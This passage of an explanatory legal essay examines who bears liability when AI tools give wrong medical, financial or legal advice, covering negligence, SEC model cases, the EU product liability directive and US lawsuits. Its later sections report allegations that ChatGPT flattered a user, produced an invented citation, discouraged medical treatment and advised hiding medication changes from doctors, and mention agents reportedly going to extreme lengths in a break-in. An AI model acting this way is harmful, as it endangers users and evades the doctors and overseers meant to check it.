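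Under the review condition, the doctor checks the software in place of the regulator. She can check a recommendation if the software shows which guideline and test results it used, but she can't check a bare risk score. If she skips the check, a claimant can argue that she left out the step that justified using unregulated software. General chatbots are a harder case. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for an American surgeons' society, warns that regulators have not evaluated them as decision support and calls their clinical outputs unreliable and potentially dangerous. The warning about regulation is sound, but many AI systems outscored generalist doctors in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

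Court decisions give little guidance so far. In a review published in 2024, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford University found 51 American decisions about physical injuries involving software, most of it not AI. In one of them, *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court allowed a claim against a software company to proceed. The claim was that the company's confusing ordering software had misled hospital staff about the care they had scheduled. Vos wrote in his foreword to the taskforce's statement that few cases about harm from AI of any kind had reached the courts.

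### The hospital's own duty

When several companies contribute to a diagnosis, a patient may not know whose carelessness hurt him. In England he can often still sue the hospital. An NHS trust is vicariously liable for its employees, so it is legally responsible when a radiologist it employs uses AI carelessly. It cannot be vicariously liable for the AI itself, because the law does not treat software as a person who can commit a wrong.

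The non-delegable duty covers some of the remaining cases. The modern test comes from *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a ten-year-old girl suffered a brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The Supreme Court held that an organisation can be liable for harm caused by a contractor's carelessness if the contractor was performing part of the organisation's duties, and the claimant was vulnerable, was in the organisation's care and had no control over how it performed those duties.

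The taskforce applies this reasoning to a trust that buys a diagnostic AI tool. Diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has taken on, so the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect. The Court of Appeal had suggested otherwise in *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2009), where it held that a London hospital did not owe a non-delegable duty for an outside laboratory's work on a tissue sample, partly because the hospital was not treating the person who supplied it. The man with the missed tumour was his hospital's own patient, so his claim would be stronger.

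The taskforce added this analysis after consulting on a draft. Mishcon de Reya reads it as making a trust probably liable even if the trust was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. That is correct if the developer was careless. If the developer was also careful, the *Woodland* test is not met and the liability gap remains. A court could close the gap by treating a wrong output as a failure of care in itself, but hospitals would then be strictly liable for AI errors while patients of human doctors still had to prove carelessness.

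Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) says that a trust held liable under this duty may also seek a contribution under a 1978 statute from the party at fault, such as the developer. The statute helps only if the developer is itself liable to the patient, so a careful trust would also want a contract in which the developer promises to cover such claims. American hospitals, by contrast, may be liable for carelessly implementing or overseeing AI, according to Hashimoto and colleagues, so a patient who sues on this basis would have to show that the hospital itself was at fault.

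### When the tool is better than its overseer

The main objection to the reasonable-care view is that a duty to oversee a tool makes little sense if the tool is more accurate than the overseer. Clyde & Co concedes that the taskforce's two demands seem to "sit uneasily" together, because they may require a radiologist both to use a superior system and to supervise it.

The results depend heavily on the kind of oversight. In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 patients have a tumour, and the tool misses 5% of tumours. Suppose the radiologist misses 15%, the tool and the radiologist each wrongly flag 10% of healthy people, and their errors are unrelated.

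| Who decides | Tumours missed | Healthy people sent for tests |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist, whatever the tool shows | 30 | 980 |
| The tool alone | 10 | 980 |
| Either of them can send a patient for tests | 1.5 | 1,862 |

If the radiologist overrules the tool whenever she disagrees with it, twenty more people go home with an undetected tumour. If she can add a warning but not cancel one, she still helps despite being less accurate than the tool, because she catches most of what it misses. A duty to oversee the tool is then compatible with the tool being better than she is. At $50 a scan, rereading the 8,830 scans the tool cleared costs about $52,000 for each extra tumour found, with about a hundred false alarms per extra tumour. The benefit disappears if she tends to miss the same tumours as the tool.

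Berz cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining doctors and AI were more accurate than either alone, because doctors and AI made different errors. The study used realistic written cases, so it is better evidence of what oversight could achieve than of what it achieves on a busy ward.

A second answer is that an overseer can be useful without being better at the task. She may notice that the image belongs to another patient, that her own patient is younger than anyone in the trials, or that he is coughing blood although his scan is supposedly clear. This is closer to the taskforce's requirement that professionals understand a system and its risks. Berz would add a procedure for disagreements in high-stakes cases, such as automatic referral to a second doctor when the system's confidence is low.

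These replies depend on the overseer having time to think. In his Sydney lecture, Vos predicted that a judge given 1,000 decisions to approve would end up accepting the machine's recommendations under economic and time pressure. A radiologist with a long queue of scans is in the same position. Vos also warned against illogically holding AI to a different standard from people, whose mistakes the law already tolerates.

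Clyde & Co expects the Bolam test to decide the matter, which would let a doctor accept a proven tool's result without checking it once enough responsible colleagues did the same. The duty to oversee may therefore shrink as tools improve, and the taskforce accepts that reasonable care changes with technology. This makes the reasonable-care view more flexible than a rule that professionals must check everything, but it also lets a profession lower its own standard as its members get used to a tool, unless a judge finds the practice illogical.

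## The view that firms must test and correct their models

Financial regulators require a firm that uses a model to give investment advice to test the model, describe it truthfully, monitor it and correct the faults it finds. The firm has these duties whether or not any individual adviser was careless. Regulators rarely ask whether a piece of advice turned out to be right, because careful forecasts often fail.

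Results alone are a poor way to judge a model. Suppose a model beats the market by two percentage points a year on average, but its result in a single year typically lands about ten points above or below that. Over ten years, chance alone would typically shift its average by about 10/√10 = 3.2 points, so it would trail the market in roughly one decade out of four. It would take about a century of results to clearly distinguish its advantage from luck. Checking the model's code, however, can reveal a mistake immediately.

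### What an American adviser owes

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates investment advisers in the United States under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. In a 2019 interpretation, it explained the duty of care within an adviser's fiduciary duty. The adviser must understand the client's objectives and give advice in the client's best interest. This includes investigating an investment well enough not to rely on materially wrong or incomplete information. An adviser who chooses the brokers must also seek the best execution of trades. The adviser must keep monitoring for as long as the relationship calls for it. A contract can narrow the relationship, but a client can't waive the duty altogether.

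The SEC applies the same duty to robo-advisers, services whose software chooses a client's investments, usually after an online questionnaire. Under guidance its staff published in 2017, a robo-adviser should explain in plain language what its algorithm does, what it assumes and where it may fail. Its questionnaire should collect enough information to support the advice and should catch contradictory answers. The firm should test the code before using it, monitor it afterwards, supervise any outside company that wrote it, and tell clients about changes that could materially affect their portfolios.

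In 2021 SEC examiners reported that they had sent letters listing deficiencies to nearly all the advisers they inspected for a review of electronic advice. Some advisers didn't test whether the platform's advice matched the client's objectives.

The SEC does not have to prove that the firm meant harm, because carelessness is enough under one of the Act's main antifraud provisions. It also does not have to show that a client lost money, which a claimant in a negligence case must do. Advisers also need written compliance procedures, and the SEC can penalise a firm for lacking them.

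### A hidden coding error

AXA Rosenberg, a Californian money manager, chose investments with a model designed by its co-founder, Barr Rosenberg. An error introduced into the code in April 2007 sent some risk figures to the portfolio-building program as decimals instead of percentages, so a risk of 5% arrived as 0.05 and counted for far too little. According to Associated Press' *AXA Rosenberg Paying $242M To Settle Case On Code*, the error disabled a key part of the model's risk management.

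Rosenberg learned of the error in June 2009. He told others to keep quiet and not to fix it immediately, and in October he denied that the model had any significant errors, as PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Charges Quant Manager With Fraud* (2011) reports. The firm left the error in place for five months. It told clients in April 2010, after the SEC had begun examining the problem, according to Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011).

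The SEC charged three of the group's companies with securities fraud in February 2011. They agreed to pay clients $217 million, pay a $25 million penalty and hire an independent consultant who understood quantitative investing, according to a database of SEC cases at NYU Law. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry (Courthouse News' *SEC Whacks Quant*). Investors led by four pension funds won another $65 million in a private settlement. Neither Rosenberg nor the firm admitted wrongdoing when they settled with the SEC.

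The $217 million covered the whole loss from the error, including losses from the two years before Rosenberg learned of it. If the loss had built up evenly, only about $35 million would have come after June 2009. The SEC's case was about concealment, but the settlement also repaid clients for losses caused by an honest mistake. If the firm had disclosed the error at once, those clients might have had to prove that the original testing was careless.

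The firm also lost business because of the concealment. Its assets under management fell from about $70 billion at the end of 2009 to $29 billion in June 2011, partly because clients left over the error. At an illustrative fee of 0.5%, the firm would earn about $205 million less a year, nearly as much as the settlement. Managers who fear losing clients have a good reason to test code, but they are also tempted to hide what the tests find.

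### Models that did not work as described

The second order concerned Aegon USA Investment Management and three Transamerica companies, which sold 15 funds and strategies based on Aegon's quantitative models. Investors put in billions of dollars. SEC Actions' *Untested, Error Ridden Models Yield $97 Million SEC Settlement* (2018) describes how a single inexperienced analyst built the models, which contained numerous errors, and how the companies launched the products without substantial testing.

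Aegon found some of the errors in the summer of 2013 but did not immediately stop using all the faulty models (Wenik, 2018, *SEC orders asset manager to pay $97m over ‘faulty’ models*). The companies later dropped models without telling investors or the funds' boards, whose job is to supervise the managers on investors' behalf (Mondaq's *Four investment advisers settle SEC charges regarding faulty quantitative investment models*).

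The SEC relied on securities laws that ban misleading clients and investors and require compliance procedures. The four companies paid about $97.6 million in 2018, including $53.3 million in fees and other gains, $8 million in interest and a $36.3 million penalty. All of it went to investors. Two former Aegon executives settled separately for $65,000 and $25,000. Transamerica admitted no wrongdoing.

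This case comes closest to imposing a duty to test. The companies might have escaped liability by telling investors that a junior analyst's untested model would manage their money, but they would then have struggled to find investors. Requiring firms to describe their models truthfully therefore also pushes them to test, because few want to admit that they haven't.

### Known weaknesses left unfixed

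Two Sigma, a large New York investment firm, kept settings for its models in a database that the employees who built the models could freely edit. By March 2019 some staff had recognised weaknesses in the models that could hurt clients' returns, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. In the meantime one employee changed more than a dozen models without permission, which helped some funds and hurt others.

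The SEC (2025) charged Two Sigma with breaching its fiduciary duty by failing to reasonably address the known weaknesses, and with compliance and supervisory failures. Two Sigma had already repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that lost money, and it agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, which also covered a separate breach of the whistleblower protection rule. As in the other two cases, the parties settled, so no judge ruled on the SEC's reading of the law.

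This order extends the duty further than the one against AXA Rosenberg, because the firm had to act on a weakness that had not yet caused any loss. By the same reasoning, an adviser who knows that her chatbot invents fees for obscure funds might have to act before a client buys one. Her firm can't rewrite a language model it rents from another company, but it can block such questions, make the chatbot look fees up in a database, or stop using the chatbot.

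### Cases about automated and AI advice

The SEC's robo-adviser cases follow the same pattern. In 2023 Betterment agreed to pay a $9 million penalty, to be distributed to affected clients, over a service that sells losing investments to reduce tax. The firm had switched from checking accounts daily to every other day without properly telling clients, and coding errors had stopped the service from working for some of them. More than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits. In 2022 three Schwab companies paid $187 million because their robo-adviser held clients' money in cash that earned income for Schwab. Schwab's own analyses showed that this would leave clients worse off under most market conditions, but the companies did not disclose it.

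The early cases about AI itself mostly concerned exaggerated claims. In March 2024 Delphia paid $225,000 for claiming that it used AI and clients' data to choose investments when it did not. Global Predictions paid $175,000 over claims that included calling itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Neither case was about the quality of the advice.

In the best-known private dispute, the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Kin-kan put money into an account run by K1, a system that read news and social media to predict share prices. The account lost more than $20 million in one day in February 2018. Tyndaris, the firm that sold K1, sued him in London for $3 million in unpaid fees. He counterclaimed for about $23 million, and his lawyers focused less on the trades than on the argument that the firm had exaggerated what K1 could do. No court published a ruling on who was right.

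### Similar duties elsewhere

The SEC withdrew a proposed rule on conflicts of interest in predictive technology in 2025, which left American firms under the older, general duties. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, likewise told its members in 2024 that its existing rules apply to generative AI, whether a firm builds the tool or buys it. In its oversight report for 2026, FINRA warns of hallucinations and bias. It suggests that firms test a tool before and after launch, log prompts and outputs, record which version of the model they used, and have people review the results. It also notes that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, may act without a person's approval or go beyond what the user intended.

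The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, took a similar position in 2024. It said that a firm's management remains responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. Firms should check the data they feed into AI systems and test the outputs. The position also covers staff who use public chatbots without their managers' knowledge. ESMA's guidelines on robo-advice add that a firm should suspend the advice if it detects an error in its algorithm that is likely to make the advice unsuitable.

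The Australian regulator, ASIC, has expected the same of robo-advisers since 2016. They must also be able to reconstruct past versions of their algorithms for seven years, which would help an investor prove what advice a tool gave her and why. In 2024 ASIC reviewed 624 uses of AI by 23 financial firms and found that nearly half the firms had no policies on bias or fairness to consumers.

These regulators' investment rules all put the burden on the firm that serves the client. An adviser who buys a poor model can't defend herself by blaming the developer, because choosing and supervising the developer was part of her job.

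### The FCA's rules and the Mills Review

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also relies on general rules and says it does not plan extra regulations for AI. The Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including products that meet their needs, fair value and communications they can understand. Firms must also avoid causing foreseeable harm. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a named executive must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in her area, and the FCA can hold her personally accountable.

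*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review commissioned by the FCA's board, examined how well these rules would work for AI. It described five roles for the person involved. In the first she uses AI as a tool, in the second she works alongside it, and in the third she decides after it makes a recommendation. In the fourth she authorises actions the AI has prepared, and in the fifth she only monitors it while it acts within limits. Mills concluded that the Senior Managers Regime works well in the first three roles. Oversight gets harder in the fourth, and in the fifth a firm may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. An executive remains responsible in principle, but nobody yet knows what would count as reasonable steps when the system makes thousands of small decisions.

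Mills also thought that traditional testing would not be enough. Firms often validate a model once, which suits a formula that stays the same. But a language model can hallucinate, and its behaviour can drift after the firm has approved it or when the supplier changes it. He recommended that firms keep testing the system once it is in use and have controls that detect when it goes outside expected bounds.

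The FCA has since published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on systems that take actions themselves. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms and their senior managers keep their regulatory obligations when they use such systems. They therefore remain answerable to the regulator, but clients gain no new right to compensation.

### When a chatbot becomes an adviser

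These duties apply only to someone the law treats as a financial firm or adviser. Under the Advisers Act, an investment adviser is someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. The Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications of general and regular circulation.

*Lowe v. SEC* (1985) is the leading case on that exclusion. The SEC had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an adviser after criminal convictions, one of them for misappropriating a client's money. He kept publishing investment newsletters, and the SEC sued to stop him. The Supreme Court ruled for Lowe because his newsletters gave every reader the same commentary, regardless of their portfolio or needs. The Court reasoned that the Act was aimed at personal relationships of trust, where a dishonest adviser can do the most damage.

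A chatbot fits this exclusion badly because it has no publication schedule and tailors its answers to the finances each user describes. The nearest precedent involved a stock tipster known as Tokyo Joe, who sold advice through a website, chat room and emails. He relied on *Lowe*, but in 2000 a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss the SEC's case, which alleged that he had given subscribers individual advice and misled them.

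The maker of a general chatbot can also argue that it sells a writing and research tool, so it isn't in the business of giving investment advice, and that subscribers pay the same price whether or not they ever mention money. But the SEC staff has traditionally held that a person who gives specific advice about securities more than rarely can be in that business, even if it is a small part of their work. The maker could invoke the First Amendment as well. Three justices in *Lowe* would have decided the case on that ground, though the argument is weaker for personal advice. A tool that explains what a bond is would probably remain outside the Act, while one that recommends a portfolio to a named user is much closer to being an adviser.

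The British test also depends on personal recommendations. Mills found that general-purpose chatbots may now give advice much like a regulated adviser's while remaining outside the FCA's authority. About 26% of people trust them for financial advice, while only 9% use a traditional adviser. Many chatbot users don't realise that they may have little formal recourse if the answer is wrong. Regulated firms complained to Mills that the rules stop them from offering equally personal help. Strict duties on these firms may therefore push consumers toward chatbots that have no such duties.

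The FCA's view is that a general-purpose chatbot does not give regulated advice when people ask it about their money. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), Fatchett argues that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny, though he accepts that there are real legal complications. Mills recommended that the FCA review the question within three to six months of his July report. In October the FCA's Jessica Rusu said the boundary was becoming blurred (Professional Adviser). Days later the FCA's head of consumer investments said it would not push for new legislation (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). The FCA has instead urged AI providers to make the limits of their financial guidance clearer (EconoTimes, *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*, 2026).

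### The investor harmed by a well-run model

Duties to test and correct models suit the faults described in the SEC's orders. One error in AXA Rosenberg's code affected hundreds of portfolios, and few clients could have found it themselves. A regulator could examine the code once and recover money for every affected client. But the duties work only if someone discovers the fault, and a firm that hides one may never be examined.

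Duties to test and correct models do much less for an investor whose adviser met them. If the firm tested the model, described it honestly and corrected what it found, it has breached nothing, so her loss falls into the liability gap. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the US Supreme Court also held that clients can't sue for damages under the Advisers Act's antifraud section. Under the Act, they can only have the contract cancelled and recover what they paid, less the value of what they received. Even if a court decided that a chatbot was an adviser, a user who lost $50,000 on its advice might recover only part of a $20 monthly subscription under the Act. She could still sue under state law, but she would normally have to prove fault, and her contract may limit what she can claim.

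British clients are better placed. Private investors can sue an authorised firm for breaking many of the FCA's detailed rules, including those on suitable advice, though not for breaching the Consumer Duty. They can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable and so has some discretion to help a client even when a court would not. In 2025 the government proposed that a firm that has followed the FCA's rules should count as having acted fairly, which would remove much of that discretion.

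Leaving the loss with the investor is defensible for forecasts. Suppose a sound model leaves half its clients $1,000 better off than the market and half $1,000 worse off. Clients as a group have lost nothing, but an adviser who had to compensate the losers would pay out an average of $500 per client while the winners kept their gains. Fees would rise to cover this, and every client would in effect be buying insurance against bad luck in the market. A missed tumour is different because no other patient gains from it.

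The argument does not work for mistakes of fact. If a tool misstates this year's limit on pension contributions, a client who relies on it may pay in too much and face a tax charge, and nobody else gains a matching amount. A firm that had tested the tool thoroughly could still say that it took reasonable steps, and the client would have to pay the charge unless the ombudsman helped her.

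## The view that makers should pay for defective advice

A firm that properly tested its AI tool may owe nothing for a wrong answer about pension contributions, and the company that built the tool usually pays nothing either. Supporters of makers' liability think the builder should pay, and they draw on an argument Justice Roger Traynor made in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944). A bottle had exploded in a Californian waitress's hand, and Traynor wrote that the bottler should pay even if nobody could show that it had been careless. He argued that a manufacturer, unlike the victim, can anticipate some hazards and stop them from recurring. It can also insure against the remaining injuries and recover the premiums through its prices. California's Supreme Court adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963.

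Traynor's reasons apply well to AI tools. A maker tests its tool on thousands of questions, so it usually knows the error rate better than any hospital or law firm. It can also lower the rate for every user at once, for example by adding a second check like Demir's.

If makers spread the cost of every error through their prices, buyers could end up choosing a less accurate alternative. The scan-reading tool in the earlier example missed 10 tumours in 10,000 scans. If each miss cost the patient $200,000 on average (an invented figure), a maker that compensated all of them would have to add $200 to the price of a scan. The radiologist working alone missed 30 tumours, but she pays only for careless errors. If a quarter of her misses were careless, compensating those patients would add $150 a scan. A hospital that compared only these costs would choose the radiologist, even though she misses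 three times as many tumours. Existing laws make makers pay only when a product is defective, not for every error.

### How the EU directive treats software

The European Union has moved furthest toward this view. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive that Burton applied to infected blood. It makes software a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and makes AI companies liable as manufacturers. A hospital that builds a tool for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, as does a company that substantially modifies someone else's tool and then supplies it. Free, open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any business, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

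It is less clear whether the directive covers advice. Under its preamble, information, such as the content of a media file or e-book, is not a product. This matches *KRONE*, the EU Court's ruling on the horseradish column. A chatbot's maker could argue that its answers are information too. A claimant could reply that an e-book's text is fixed before it is sold, while a chatbot produces its answers by running software on the user's question, and the EU recognises in the preamble that running software can cause damage. The claimant's argument looks stronger, particularly for a tool that marks scans, but the EU Court has not decided the point.

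The directive keeps the old test of the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and adds that a product is also defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after release. Several of the details matter for tools that sometimes err:

- If a product exists to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm does, the court must take into account its failure to do so. Cancer-detection software arguably belongs in this group.
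- Warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a maker can't escape liability just by printing a miss rate on the label.
- A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.
- A product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

None of this settles whether a single missed tumour is a defect or whether the claimant must show that the tool misses too many tumours. The smoke-alarm rule favours the claimant, but a court could still find, as English judges did with hip implants, that nobody is entitled to expect a tool that never fails.

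### Evidence and presumptions

Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Makers hold most of the evidence, so the directive helps claimants get it. If a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The maker may even have to compile new documents from its data. The man with the missed tumour could ask for the tool's miss rate on small tumours and for any tests of a more cautious setting.

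The court presumes that the product was defective if the maker doesn't disclose what it should, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once a claimant has established a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

A further presumption helps claimants when a system is opaque. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, without explaining how the AI works internally. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

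These rules could change the result in the earlier example, in which there was only a 37.5% chance that a tool's raised miss rate had harmed the patient. Under the directive, a patient who had proved the tool defective could ask the court to presume causation, since a tool that misses too many tumours would be expected to cause this kind of harm. The maker would reply that there was a 62.5% chance the tumour would have gone undetected anyway, and national courts will have to decide whether that is enough to rebut the presumption.

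Makers can still use the development-risks defence, but they must show that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect at any time while the product was in their control. A maker that keeps updating a chatbot may remain in control of it indefinitely. A maker also cannot avoid liability by showing that its own later update introduced the defect.

### Which losses the directive covers

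The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. Only individuals can claim, not companies. A patient who wins can recover the income she lost through her injury.

Financial loss alone does not trigger liability under the directive. A client who loses a lawsuit or her savings after taking a tool's advice must rely on other law, such as contract or national negligence law. The directive therefore does much for patients but almost nothing for most clients of lawyers and financial advisers. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

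For claims that it does cover, the maker cannot limit its liability by contract. The maker also cannot reduce what it owes a patient by showing that a doctor was also careless, although it may later seek a contribution from others who are liable. The patient's own fault can reduce the award.

### National laws and the English gap

The directive applies to products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. Tools on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules unless the maker substantially modifies them, and an update or continued learning can count as a substantial modification. Claimants will therefore argue about when a chatbot that changes every few weeks became a new product.

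Member states must pass their own laws by 9 December 2026. The first did so around the turn of the year, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. Germany's government approved a draft in December 2025, and A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026) reports that parliament held its first reading on 4 March and that the law is due to take effect on 9 December. France was further behind early in the year. The *PLD Implementation Tracker* recorded a parliamentary question about when the justice ministry would present a bill, but no reply. If a country misses the deadline, a patient can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but she can ask a court to read existing law in line with it as far as possible, or sue the state for being late.

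England has kept the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that the Act probably does not cover software by itself, though it may cover a smart fridge that contains AI. On that reasoning, a patient might have a strict liability claim if the scan-reading software came built into the scanner, but not if the hospital ran it in the cloud. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act, including how it should deal with digital products and AI. Northern Ireland has to implement the EU directive, so patients there may soon have a claim that patients in England do not.

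An English patient who has no product claim must show that the maker was negligent. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The taskforce adds that much depends on the system's capabilities and how closely people supervised it.

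### *Garcia* and the American rules

American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about its ideas or expressions. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her reasoning.

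Wrong advice is hard to place on either side of Conway's line. If a chatbot gives a user dangerous instructions for stopping a drug, she can object to what it wrote or to a design that lets it write such instructions without sending her to her doctor. Lawyers who want to rely on *Garcia* and avoid the result in *Winter*, the mushroom case, will frame the claim as one about design.

When a professional uses the tool, the maker may also invoke the learned intermediary rule. In most American states, the maker of a prescription drug or device meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then weighs the risks for her patient. Courts have yet to settle how the rule applies to AI, but the maker of a regulated scan reader would have a good case for applying it. Under the rule, a maker that told the hospital and the radiologist that its software misses one tumour in twenty would not also have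 to warn the patient. Even a poor warning would not matter if the radiologist already knew the rate, because a better one would have changed nothing. The rule is mainly about warnings, so the patient can usually still argue that the design was defective.

The rule assumes that a doctor exercises her own judgement, so it fits badly when a tool discharges patients with little human input, as DERM can. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), New Jersey's Supreme Court declined to let a company use the rule as a defence after it had advertised a contraceptive directly to women. A chatbot maker has an even weaker case for using it, since the chatbot advises the patient with no doctor present.

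Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability and argue that someone else was at fault. The statute creates no new liability, so a claimant must still prove negligence or a defect.

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. Companies could not use their terms of service to waive this liability. The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, which the EU directive leaves out, so it could help the clients of lawyers and financial advisers as well as patients. Congress has not passed it. The RISE Act,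 a rival bill, would instead protect developers that make certain disclosures.

### The suit over legal advice

The best-known suit over legal advice from an AI was brought by the insurer Nippon Life, whose opponent had received the advice. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon Life in January 2024 and released it from any further claims. A year later her lawyer told her that she could not reopen the case. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) summarises the insurer's account of what happened next. She uploaded the lawyer's messages to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT agreed that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 filings in two lawsuits. The filings included an invented citation.

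In a complaint filed in Chicago in March 2026, Nippon Life (2026) accused OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, assisting her abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*.

OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. It argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do so, and that she was responsible for her own arguments, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*. It also argued that a program that predicts words cannot know about a contract or intend anyone to break it. Nippon Life answered that the defendant is OpenAI, which is responsible for its tool, and alleged that the company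 knew about the conversations because it monitors chats. The insurer later pointed to OpenAI's account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which described the company's agents as going to extreme lengths to reach a goal. The case was still pending in October.

The claim over the settlement looks weak, because Nippon Life must show that OpenAI knew about this particular contract and intended Dela Torre to break it. A company does not learn about one woman's settlement just by scanning millions of conversations for abuse, even if its software seems to act with purpose.

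Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) argues that Nippon Life's case should have been about product liability. On this view, ChatGPT's design was defective because it could give a user a legal conclusion about her own case, and a reasonable alternative design would have refused. This avoids the question of whether software can practise law or intend anything. But Nippon Life's loss was in legal fees, and Illinois, like most states, does not usually allow product liability claims for purely financial loss. The proposed refusal is also very broad. It would have spared Nippon Life some expense, but it would also stop ChatGPT from telling a tenant that her eviction notice is invalid.

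### Two suits over medical advice

Product liability fits the medical cases better because they involve bodily harm. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports his allegation that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that nearly killed him. The advice often came with spiritual guidance, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Winters also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and of putting engagement and profit ahead of safety. OpenAI has publicly replied that ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals.

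The other suit concerns Bowen Wan, a software engineer at Amazon who had epilepsy and died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman in a California court on 27 October. They allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to stop her medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). She went from 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to none. They also allege that ChatGPT advised her to hide the changes from her doctors (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*). The suit claims product liability and unlicensed medical practice. When the parents filed, no court had tested the allegation that stopping the drug contributed to her death (EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026).

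The two suits may differ on causation. Winters has to show that he would have gone to a doctor in time if ChatGPT had not reassured him. The Wans have to show that their daughter would have kept taking her medication, or at least stopped it under supervision, and that this would have saved her. If the chat logs contain the advice to hide the changes, they will help the Wans' case, because a doctor who knew might have intervened.

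Other cases in San Francisco may settle some of the law first. In February 2026 a judge there ordered twelve suits against OpenAI coordinated, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The suits concern the model GPT-4o, and most involve suicide or a mental health crisis. A ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product would matter to anyone suing over its advice in California.

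### Practising without a licence

American states forbid people to practise law or medicine without a licence. The definition of legal practice can be very wide. Nippon Life's complaint quotes a 1933 Illinois Supreme Court ruling that it includes all advice to clients in matters connected with the law. Kalish argues that if an unlicensed friend had done what ChatGPT allegedly did for Dela Torre, the case against the friend would be "open-and-shut". Nippon Life relied on an Illinois statute written for individuals, but Kalish considers a later one, a 1917 statute that bars corporations from providing legal services, the more obvious fit for OpenAI.

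These claims attract plaintiffs because they don't depend on whether the advice was wrong or how often the tool errs. For the same reason, they are a poor remedy for bad advice. If drawing up a medication schedule is practising medicine, ChatGPT breaks the law even when the schedule is perfect. A court that accepted the argument would in effect ban chatbots from giving tailored advice, rather than requiring their makers to pay for mistakes.

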